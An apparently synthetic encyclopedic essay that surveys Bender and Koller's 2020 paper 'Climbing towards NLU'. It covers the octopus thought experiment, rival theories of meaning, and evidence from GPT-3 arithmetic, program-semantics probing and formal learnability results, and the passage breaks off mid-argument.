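# Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" (2020): meaning, form and what language models can learn

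## The paper and its definition of meaning

Emily M. Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is a position paper about whether a computer can learn what language means from text alone. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds language software, and natural language understanding (NLU) is the part of it that deals with meaning. Both authors are computational linguists, Bender at the University of Washington and Koller at Saarland University in Germany. They presented the paper in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, NLP's leading conference, which was held online. It won the award for best paper on the conference's theme, "Taking Stock of Where We've Been and Where We're Going".

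The argument began on Twitter in 2018, when a blog post and a reply to it set off a long exchange that some people came to call the Semantics Megathread, as Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). The participants disagreed over whether a model that sees only raw text can learn the meaning of a sentence. A week later the NLP researcher Sebastian Ruder took a middle position in his newsletter item *Learning Meaning in NLP*. He argued that predicting text gives a model some signal about meaning, but that the model needs stronger built-in assumptions to get much further. Bender kept having the same argument with new people. In an oral history of the field that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, she recalls that Koller suggested ending it by writing it up as peer-reviewed research, but she says the argument continued anyway.

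The debate was about BERT, which Google released in October 2018, and later OpenAI's GPT-2. BERT learned to fill in words blanked out of sentences, using the words on either side; given "A robin is a ___", its first guess is "bird". GPT-2 learned to predict what came next in a stretch of web text. Neither received pictures or any separate record of what the writers had wanted to achieve. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, whether it works on characters, words or sentences, and whether or not it works in sequence. Both models fit this definition, but many systems now called language models don't, because their developers train them further, often on people's judgements of their answers.

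Bender and Koller's thesis is that a system which learns from form alone "has a priori no way to learn meaning". This learnability claim is a priori because it rests on what the training data contain, not on experiments. They also make a behavioural claim, that a sufficiently sensitive test of such a system's language use would reveal that it has not learned meaning, and they illustrate it with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable. They were objecting to the habit, in research papers and the press, of describing models like BERT as understanding language. Their argument depends on what they mean by form and meaning.

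### Form, intent and the two relations

Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a digital text, or movements of a speaker's vocal tract or a signer's hands and face. People produce it for a purpose, which Bender and Koller call the communicative intent. A speaker may want to pass on information, get someone to do something, or just socialise.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. Of all the possible pairs in E × I, M contains only those (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that the listener open a certain window, but not with the wish to know somebody's date of birth. Since M is a relation, one expression can go with many intents and one intent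 with many expressions. On this definition, understanding means retrieving i given e.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that an intent is always about something outside language. This need not be something physical. Intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, computer file systems or a situation that exists only in the speaker's imagination. A customer who asks a bank to move fifty pounds into savings, for example, has an intent about a ledger entry. What a speaker intends to convey can also be false, because speakers make mistakes and tell lies. A listener who understands a lie has still recovered what the liar wanted to convey.

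Between the expression and the intent comes conventional meaning, also called standing meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context of use. Each language supplies a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, whose pairs (e, s) join expressions to their conventional meanings. Semanticists have competing theories of what an s looks like, and Bender and Koller take no side among them. They require only that an s have an interpretation, for instance some way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. (They set aside the fact that languages change and that speakers share them only incompletely.)

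In a conversation, the speaker has an intent i and chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits that intent in the situation. The listener hears e, reconstructs s, and infers i from s, what they know about the situation, and what they think the speaker has in mind.

One of the paper's examples, from the psychologist Herbert Clark, shows how much the last step can involve: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." The expression e is that string of nine words. By the ordinary conventions of English, its standing meaning s is an instruction never to invite two journeys to one party. Nobody can invite a journey, so the listener has to use the situation to work out the intent i. If the two are drawing up a guest list, a "China trip" must be a person who has recently been to China. The intent is then advice against inviting two such people together, presumably because people back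 from a distant place like to talk about it and each would want to lead the conversation. Only e would appear in a collection of text. The guest list and the speaker's worry about a dull party would not, although the collection would contain many other sentences about parties, travellers and bores. Much of the later dispute concerns how far those sentences can make up for the missing situation.

Bender and Koller argue that training data consisting only of form hold too little signal for a machine to learn either M or C. Even the conventional meanings of English words cannot be learned this way, they say, because a conventional meaning also needs an interpretation in something other than language. They connect this to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. For example, a person who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary written only in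 Chinese, since every definition leads to more Chinese.

### Rival accounts of meaning

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021), then at New York University, finds the proof of the learnability claim straightforward and convincing under "some (but not all)" mainstream definitions of meaning. If meaning concerns the relation between language and a reality outside it, a system whose only contact with the world is language cannot access meaning. Bowman points out that, by this definition, a translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone and consult it whenever it interpreted a sentence, yet its work would not involve meaning, however good the translations were. So the learnability claim alone does not predict how a model will perform on tasks that take place wholly in language. Bender and Koller come close to granting this when they remark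 that accurate machine translation might turn out not to require understanding.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) defend a definition of meaning under which the proof fails. They deny that an expression gets its meaning by being paired with something outside language. They defend conceptual role theory, on which a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps that were clear glass, too small to see, or only an online record, and people would still count them as stamps, because someone pays for them so that a letter gets delivered. The relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" fix the concept, which no list of past stamps could do. Another example is the equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration to one another. Most people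 who use it sensibly could say little about what any of the three ultimately is.

On this account, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has already learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill add that we can't determine which meanings a system has from its training data, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to each other. This is a direct objection to the words "a priori" in the thesis.

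Another of Piantadosi and Hill's objections fails. They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, determines meaning, and they list expressions that have meaning but stand for nothing: "justice", "perpetual motion machine", "king of San Francisco". But M pairs expressions with intents, not objects, and it explicitly allows intents about hypothetical worlds, such as the intent of someone speculating about where a king of San Francisco would live. Piantadosi and Hill's positive proposal is a stronger challenge than their counterexamples. If a listener understands the imaginary kingdom through connected concepts, there is no object that a text-only learner lacks access to, and Bender and Koller need another reason why the connections cannot come from text. Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's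 conceptual role, and they grant that the octopus lacks other aspects, such as knowledge of what things look like.

Reto Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, objects to the pairing itself. He classes the definition as a correspondence theory, on which words have meaning because they map onto non-linguistic things. He defends a pragmatist view instead, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom. On this view, language is first of all a social practice, and the community's norms for correct use give sentences their meaning. English speakers can claim that something is a dog by uttering "this is a dog" but can claim nothing by uttering "tkr br drkg", because they have a norm only for the first. No further link between the word and the animal is necessary. He would therefore drop the requirement that a conventional meaning have an interpretation in something beyond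 language. And since people who follow norms leave patterns in what they write, a language model can infer the norms from those patterns.

"Correspondence theory" fits C better than it fits M, because a definition that starts from what speakers are trying to do with their words is already some way towards pragmatism. Bender and Koller also anticipated the slogan "meaning is use". They answer that use is the use of language in the world to get something across to real people, which is different from the distribution of words in a corpus. Gubelmann's own example partly supports them. Under the norm for "this is a dog", a speaker is right only when the thing in question is a dog, and a corpus seldom records what the speaker was looking at. Whether written traces are enough to infer the norm is therefore a question about learning, and Gubelmann's answer relies on the successes of language models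 since ChatGPT. Those successes count against the behavioural claim but are weaker evidence about what meaning consists in.

Another objection accepts that words are linked to the world but denies that the speaker must have learned the link. Externalists in the philosophy of language, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that what a word refers to depends largely on its history in a community. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models through the example of a student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano even though he could not tell Peano from Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in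 sand would not refer to anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano, and a model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position. The forms in its input have a history of use, and that history can determine what they refer to whether or not the model has access to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even the slight, implicit intention to use a name as its community uses it. Steffen Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that lacking such an intention need not prevent reference, at least for proper names and many general terms. His argument assumes that models have no mental states like ours. Mitchell Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial and offers an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin,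 the philosopher of speech acts. Koch (2025) defends his original account in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*

Even if Koch is right that a model's words can refer, the learnability claim survives, for a reason Mandelkern and Linzen give in a footnote. They ask whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between forms and meanings, and have in mind a broader notion of meaning than reference. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke knows next to nothing about him. Similarly, every name in a model's output could refer without the model recovering anyone's intent, and by Bender and Koller's definition it would still not understand a sentence. Koch's complaint that they do not separate meaning from reference is fair for the octopus story, which depends on what words like "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but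 less fair as a criticism of M, which relates expressions to communicative intents.

### How far the dispute is about a word

Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that they have defined meaning wrongly. They reply that theirs is a working definition, as general as they could make it, and that its crucial point is the link between form and something that is not language. They concede that a machine could perhaps learn from text alone to draw graphs of the semantic relations among the words in a sentence. But they consider such graphs a sort of deep syntax, and argue that equating them with meaning ignores what people use language for.

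This works well against someone who thinks meaning is only structure in text, but none of the rivals thinks that. Piantadosi and Hill describe concepts that belong to minds that reason about the world, Gubelmann's norms govern what people do with one another, and externalists trace words back to actual people and substances. All of them tie language to something outside the text. They disagree with Bender and Koller about what that is and whether the learner must have access to it.

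Some of the disagreement is plainly about how to use the word "meaning". If a system had read everything ever written about coconuts but could not pick one out of a row of fruit, Piantadosi and Hill would credit it with much of the meaning of "coconut" and note one missing aspect. Bender and Koller would say it had learned a reflection of meaning, not meaning itself. Both sides could agree about everything the system can do. Bender has called it a "category error" to attribute an understanding of meaning to a system that has seen only form, and Michael observes that some AI researchers may see this as a quibble about definitions. In the coconut case, those researchers have a point. The same doubt applies to a 2022 survey, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which about half of NLP researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial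 sense. Respondents who expected the same behaviour from a model could have given opposite answers.

Other disagreements do not depend on terminology. Placing intents outside language does not show that text contains too little information about them, and Bowman was arguably too generous to the proof on this point. If text preserves enough about the intents and situations behind it, a learner might recover M, or a good part of it, on Bender and Koller's own definition. They also make a prediction about behaviour. Whether the system that has read everything about coconuts could give sound advice on building something out of coconuts and rope is a factual question, whatever we call what the system has learned.

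## The octopus test and what language models have done since

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They exchange messages over an undersea cable, using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and can listen for as long as he likes. In time he can predict B's replies very accurately. He also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. But if he were shown a coconut and a mango, he couldn't say which was which.

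Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B. This works at first because the islanders mostly make small talk. In *Neural language models*, University of Washington course slides from 2023 in which Bender reused the conference talk, one islander admires a sunset and the other replies that it reminds them of lava lamps. O can produce remarks like that because they only have to fit the conversation, whatever the islands are like.

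Next A invents a coconut catapult. She sends detailed instructions for building it, and asks how B got on and what B would improve. O can't build it because he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He does remember how B answered similarly worded messages about mangoes and nails, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that A alone gives this reply its meaning. She assumes that the writer is B and that anyone who writes to her in English means something by it, so she infers an intent that nobody had.

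Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. A pleasant reply is no longer enough. Bender and Koller say O would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words "stick" and "bear" to real sticks and bears and then reasoning about them.

Bender was still relying on the point about the listener at a public debate in March 2025, where she argued that a chatbot makes sense only because we make sense of it (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). This explains well why A would find "Cool idea, great job!" meaningful. It doesn't explain a suggestion that A could try and find to work, because how generously A interprets the suggestion doesn't affect how well her catapult throws.

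### Turing, Searle and the purpose of the story

Bender and Koller describe O's deception as a weak form of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. It is weak because A has no reason to suspect that she is talking to anyone but B. The story also resembles the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a book of rules. The person gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding the questions or the answers.

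Searle assumes that the machine behaves perfectly and denies that this amounts to understanding. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, though they leave open whether passing Turing's test would make a machine intelligent. They differ from Searle because they are asking about learning. Searle's thought experiment starts with a finished rule book, presumably written by someone who knew Chinese. O has to work out his own rules from overheard messages, which on Bender and Koller's account don't contain what he needs. This makes their position riskier than Searle's, because an octopus whom A never caught would be a problem for them, while even a perfect transcript couldn't count against Searle.

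How serious this problem is depends on what the story is for. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael reads it as an illustration, not a diagnostic test. People at the conference had asked what would happen if B had never heard of bears, and had pointed out that humans are often vague and unhelpful too. Michael thinks both points miss the story's purpose, which is to show what B can draw on to answer that O can't. Bender similarly said in the conference chat that the purpose was to show what is missing from O's input. In May 2026 she described the paper's case as an argument, not an empirical hypothesis. Koller went further in the conference chat, agreeing with a participant's summary that some test will always distinguish a form-only system from one that understands. He added that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the form-only learner.

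If the paper is purely an argument, an impressive conversation cannot refute it. A critic has to attack a premise, for instance by showing that the definition of meaning is wrong or that text contains more evidence about intents than Bender and Koller allow. If Koller's prediction is part of the case, a text-only system would count against the prediction if people could talk to it about anything for years without finding it out. This would make the prediction steadily less plausible but would not disprove it, because "eventually" sets no deadline and a defender can always ask for a more sensitive test.

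These two readings are connected. If every system that has not learned meaning must fail some test, then a system that passes every test has learned meaning. So anyone who holds both the learnability claim and the behavioural claim must treat good performance by a text-only system as at least some evidence against the combination. Dropping the behavioural claim would avoid this, but the remaining position would be much closer to Searle's.

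### The paper's trials and GPT-3

Bender and Koller tried the story on a real model, GPT-2. Given a prompt saying that a bear was chasing them and that they had only sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" One appendix prints five completions of a longer bear prompt, which are entertaining but not usable as advice. Another prints five completions of "Three plus five equals", in which GPT-2 gets the sum wrong or doesn't answer it. Bender and Koller explain the bear results by saying that GPT-2 does not know what its sentences mean, and they conclude that such arithmetic is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

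Michael objects that these trials put GPT-2 at a disadvantage that O does not have in the story. O learns to imitate B and is then tested on that same task. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins "Three plus five equals" might be a joke, a riddle or a lesson about a child's mistake. A wrong continuation therefore doesn't show that the model can't add, because the prompt may not have required addition.

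In May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI published results that contradict the arithmetic claim. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, like GPT-2, but was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI's researchers generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. They gave the model no training in arithmetic. In one condition the prompt included some worked examples, and in another it contained only the question. The second condition is closer to what Bender and Koller did with GPT-2, and *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives the scores for both.

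| Task | Question only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

GPT-3 hadn't mastered arithmetic, since it failed at most sums with four or more digits. But it was a pure language model, and it could do sums harder than three plus five. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, got only about half of two-digit problems right. Both versions had the same kind of training signal, so a small model's failures are poor evidence about what that signal contains.

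GPT-3 could have memorised the answers instead of calculating them. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they could have missed some. But many of GPT-3's errors came from not carrying a one, a mistake typical of calculation rather than recall.

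Later models removed most of the remaining doubt. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four openly available models on simple addition and subtraction. The versions tested had received no instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) and no special training in arithmetic. All four scored between 98.5% and 100%. Llama 3 8B, which is less than a twentieth of the size of GPT-3, was one of those that scored 100%. The study also found that the models handle different digit positions along separate internal pathways, which would be unnecessary if the models were only looking up memorised sums. They do this even when their vocabulary contains whole numbers such as 147 as single units.

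The claim about "any pure LM" is therefore false. Arithmetic is an unusually easy case, because the answer to a sum is text and a large collection of text contains many sums with their answers, so success at sums is little evidence about the coconut example. But Bender and Koller themselves chose arithmetic as an example, because they regard it as a world outside language.

The bear example is harder to judge. The blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3 in 2020. According to Michael, the model got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael was not impressed by the advice. Branwen had engineered the prompt carefully, which someone running from a bear would have no time to do, and the model was probably repeating roughly what the US National Park Service tells visitors. The example was supposed to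 test whether B could cope with something new, foresee what A needed and invent a solution.

Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3* answers complaints about coaxing by arguing that sampling a model's output can prove that it has some knowledge but can't prove that it doesn't, because a better prompt might work where one failed. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from Bender and Koller's ten completions. But it is too generous as a rule for judging conversation, because it would excuse any failure. A writes to B as she always has, without crafting prompts, and the octopus has to reply to whatever she writes. Branwen's experiments showed that GPT-3 had absorbed usable information about bears, but not that it could have taken B's place.

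Michael thought another of OpenAI's experiments was fairer to the model. The researchers asked about 80 people per model to judge whether short news articles came from a person or a machine. Readers were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time about GPT-3, barely better than guessing. GPT-3 had learned to produce plausible web text, so the task suited its training. As Michael says, it was also a very weak test, because nobody could question the writer, introduce anything new or keep the exchange going for weeks. Bender responded that a human's capabilities surely extend far beyond journalistic prose.

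In 2026 the leading models answer both of the paper's prompts sensibly without special prompting. They also finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In the 2025 debate, Bender's opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, was already describing progress from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. Bender answered that giving a system text and getting text back only tests how closely it models its training data. If so, the same is true of the GPT-2 completions, and they can't show that GPT-2 lacked meaning.

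### Whether today's systems learn from form alone

A better defence of the paper is that its learnability claim concerns systems trained on form alone. The systems people use in 2026 have had other training, so their successes may be irrelevant to the claim.

Bender and Koller (2020) discuss data sets in which people have labelled pairs of sentences, for example to record that one follows from the other. They also discuss the cue "tl;dr" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which internet users put before a summary and which researchers added to the end of a text to make GPT-2 summarise it. In both cases, people have declared that a certain form stands for a certain relation between meanings. Bender and Koller say a system that does well with such help may have learned to find instances of the relation without understanding the text, or the declaration may have given it a signal that goes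 beyond pure form.

This exemption is hard to limit. "Tl;dr" works as a cue because GPT-2 had read thousands of summaries that web users had introduced with it, so the researcher who types it at the end of an article adds very little. If that addition is enough to take a system outside the scope of the claim, hardly any use of a language model falls within that scope, because users nearly always write prompts so that the continuation will serve some purpose.

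Later kinds of training add much more than a cue. In training on human feedback, people compare different answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. A person who judges whether an answer was helpful has to work out what the request was for, so the judgement carries information about communicative intent. This information is limited, since a preference for one answer doesn't fully specify the intent, but it is the kind that Bender and Koller said was missing.

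Developers also train models on images paired with text, which connects words to something that isn't language. In 2026 Bender conceded that such models arguably meet the paper's definition, though only in a very thin way. "Thin" seems fair. A model that has learned which pictures go with "coconut" could pick out a coconut, which O could not do, but it might still not understand why A was so pleased with her catapult.

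Reinforcement learning on checked answers provides a third connection. The model attempts a mathematical problem or writes a program, software checks the result, and the developers strengthen whatever led to correct results. When the check is running the program, training depends on what the code does and not only on how code usually looks. Bender and Koller's definition explicitly allows intents about abstract worlds such as computer systems, so this counts as grounding by their own standard.

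The defence therefore succeeds, because a chatbot's success in 2026 does not refute a claim about learning from form alone. But if the extra training puts these systems outside the learnability claim, the claim also gives no reason to deny that they understand. Bender has not always kept to this limit. In the 2025 debate, by the museum's account, she based her case against chatbots on the premise that large language models train only on the form of words. That was true of GPT-2, but by 2025 developers had been training chatbots on human feedback for years.

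The defence also doesn't apply to models that learned from text alone. GPT-3 in 2020 and the four models in *Modular Arithmetic* could add without any of the later training. How much of a chatbot's ability comes from text rather than later training is a separate question, and it bears on how much meaning anyone could recover from text.

### Memorised replies and translation

Bender and Koller consider whether an octopus with enough text might keep up the pretence without learning meaning. They reply that people constantly form new intents about their changing lives, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They accept that memorising a great many pairs might earn high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection.

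This argument assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, which arithmetic shows is wrong. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, but a short procedure can add any of them, so nobody needs to store a million answers. GPT-3 had evidently learned part of such a procedure from text, since it answered most of the three-digit problems it was given and very few of them appeared in its training data. A finite set of learned rules can handle endlessly many new messages. Bender and Koller need to argue instead that the rules O could learn from text would fail when A's situation changed in a way the old messages didn't reflect. The bear was meant to be such a case, but web text covers bears well, so a real test would need a situation that it doesn't cover well.

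Bender and Koller take more of a risk in their remark about translation. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Words relate to one another in similar ways in different languages, and these systems use those similarities to match one language to the other. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated texts, this would seem to contradict their thesis, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

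Large language models don't provide a clean test of this, because they are trained on text from the web, which includes many translations. The second option is also convenient, since Bender and Koller could say the same of any task that a form-only system performed well. Sometimes they would be right. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about pronouns that were supposed to require common sense. Asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed, Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, said it would show that the challenge "is not the test we thought it was". Systems later scored above 90% on it while still failing other tests of understanding, and researchers found that flaws in the questions had made them easier than intended. But Morgenstern was talking about a specific test, whose flaws others could look for and find. Michael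 warns that anyone who gives this answer every time has closed themselves off to all evidence.

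## Can meaning be recovered from text alone?

The learnability claim rests on a short argument with three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. The training data contain only form.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation from data that omit one side of it, unless something in the data stands in for the missing side.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on such data cannot learn meaning. Anyone who accepts their definitions will accept the first premise, and the second describes the systems they have in mind. The argument depends mostly on the third, especially its "unless" clause. Without that clause the premise would be false, because people often learn about things that their data leave out. Astronomers worked out where Neptune was from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified the planet through a telescope.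 The clause makes the premise hard to deny, but the conclusion then follows only if nothing in a large body of text stands in for the missing intents and situations. Bender and Koller don't prove this, but they support it with two thought experiments, both narrower than the octopus story, and with research on how children learn to talk.

### Running Java and looking at photos

One thought experiment uses the programming language Java. Programming languages are convenient test cases because a program has a fairly precise meaning, which is what the computer does when it runs the program. Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code that programmers have shared on GitHub. The model can be of any type and can train for as long as its developers like, but it sees only code. It has no compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions), no compiled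 instructions, and no examples of what particular programs output for particular inputs. The developers then give it a program and ask for the output. Bender and Koller say the model cannot answer, because the form of Java code contains no information about how to execute the code.

In the other thought experiment, a model trains on English text and a very large collection of photos. The photos have no captions, and nothing in the text indicates which photo it describes. The model then gets a photo and a question about it, such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" In another example, Kim has seen the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and the model has to say what is cute. To answer, the model would have to connect "dog" with certain shapes in the photo, and Bender and Koller say that nothing in its training taught it to. This is a stronger claim than the one about Java, because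 here the model has both text and photos and lacks only the pairing between them.

### What children need

Bender and Koller reject an obvious reply, that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl, in which American infants about nine months old played with a Mandarin speaker over several sessions. The infants learned to hear a difference between consonants that exists in Mandarin but not in English. Infants who got the same material from television or an audio recording did not. Bender and Koller also cite a passing remark by Catherine Snow and colleagues in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it.

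Other studies suggest that a live speaker helps by attending to the same things as the child. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers aged 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Jeffrey Farrar observed toddlers at 15 and 21 months and found that those whose caregivers more often named what the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies. On this view, language learning depends on joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it.

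The evidence gives the learnability claim less support than it seems to. Television shows people, objects and actions along with the speech, so if infants learn nothing from it, the reason can't be that it contains only language. Kuhl's infants also failed to learn a difference between sounds, which is a difference of form. Nobody thinks that recordings of Mandarin contain too little information to tell its consonants apart, so the result is about how infants learn, not what another kind of learner could extract from the same material.

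Older children do pick up languages from media. In 2020 Vanessa De Wilde and colleagues reported on 780 Dutch-speaking children in Belgium, aged 10 to 12, who had not yet had English lessons at school. A substantial number had already learned a good deal of English, and the activities that helped most were gaming, social media and speaking. These activities are interactive, which fits Bender and Koller's emphasis on interaction, and they combine words with pictures. The children also already had a first language. They were therefore not learning from form alone, but their success makes it risky to generalise from the Dutch viewers of German television.

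### Inferring what the text leaves out

Michael objects in *To Dissect an Octopus* that machine-learning systems routinely infer variables that never appear in their data. His example is the hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a system moves between unseen states and each state makes certain observations more likely. Suppose a diary records only whether its writer carried an umbrella each day. From the runs of umbrella days, an algorithm could infer that there are two kinds of weather, how long each tends to last, and which days probably belonged to which. It could not infer that people call one of them rain. But the link between the weather and its name contains far less information than the rest of the pattern, and researchers can measure the difference by counting the bits each part requires. Michael adds that this algorithm has a large advantage because its designers designed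 it to look for hidden states of this kind.

Michael makes the same point with colour words. His octopus has learned from the cable how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but it doesn't know what words like "light" and "warm" mean. The octopus then climbs ashore, and A demonstrates those few words. Now it can use "green" and "lavender" correctly, although nobody has pointed to either colour and named it. Michael thinks the octopus must have learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land.

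Bender accepted much of this in the conference chat. She wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle use them "to get a long ways". She wasn't saying that this would be easy or that such systems existed, and "a long ways" need not mean understanding very much. But if a few demonstrations are enough to make a whole vocabulary usable, the octopus must already have got most of what it needed from the text. Bender and Koller can still say that text alone doesn't provide the toe hold, but that is a much more modest claim than their thesis suggests.

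Research on real models gives the colour example some support. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes how Abdou and colleagues compared a standard map of perceived colour with the internal representations of colour words in BERT and two similar models. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report a test by Aho and colleagues in which a program was given the right pictures for some words. It then had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to the ones it had been given. It was right about 80% of the time when given 21 concepts and about 90% when given 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

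### Learning what programs do

Some text may also contain evidence of its own meaning. After Bender and Koller drafted the Java example, people pointed out to them that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that programmers use to check that their programs work. A line that begins "assertEquals(f(x)," goes on to give the value that f should return for x. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers equipped it to recognize and interpret unit tests. They said that such a learner would have partial grounding in addition to form.

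Michael answers that developers don't need to equip a model to interpret unit tests. A model that predicts code will have to predict what comes after "assertEquals(f(x),", and usually the best way to do that is to work out f(x). Ordinary code contains other clues. For example, when programmers select a list item by its position, the number nearly always falls within the list's length, so code that calculates positions is evidence about arithmetic. He does see a risk that programmers favour certain examples in their tests, and that a model couldn't tell their habits from the rules of Java.

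Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, gave a model clues of this kind and then examined its internal activity. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid, here eight squares by eight. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. The training text consisted of 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Five examples preceded each program, showing the grid square by square before and after the program ran. They trained the model only to predict the next item of this text, which never included the robot's position partway through a program. Given examples from new programs, the model wrote a program that produced the right results 92.4% of the time.

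Jin and Rinard then trained small separate classifiers, called probes, to read three things from the model's internal activity as it wrote each command: the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probes scored 82.3% on a combined measure. But if the model's activity merely recorded the commands so far, a probe might compute the robot's position from that record. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, for example so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They recalculated where the robot would have been and trained new probes on the same internal activity. If that activity had been only a record of commands, the new probes should have done just as well. Instead, the score of the most powerful probes fell to 76.1%, and that of the simplest fell from 63.2% to 53.1%. The model had therefore learned to represent something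 of what its programs did. But the most powerful probes evidently computed much of the answer themselves, since they still scored that high under rules the model had never encountered.

This doesn't refute the Java thought experiment, because that rules out sample inputs and outputs and every program here came with five examples of them. But it counts heavily against Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests, at least for a tiny language without loops or conditions, because nobody built the model to interpret the examples. Bender and Koller may call the examples partial grounding, but the examples are text, so the model would still have learned that grounding from form.

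### What assertions can and cannot teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied mathematically how far assertions could take a learner. Let e and e′ be two expressions in a language L, let κ be the text around them, and let ⟦e | κ⟧ be the value of e in that context. The learner can put questions to an oracle, which answers

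ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

In effect, the learner can ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context and always get a correct answer. It must use a finite number of these questions to build a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. It is less than Bender and Koller mean by understanding, since the learner never has to connect a value to anything outside the language.

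If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can always succeed. For a given expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and records the position of the first match. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number. The search always ends because the expression itself is one of the strings.

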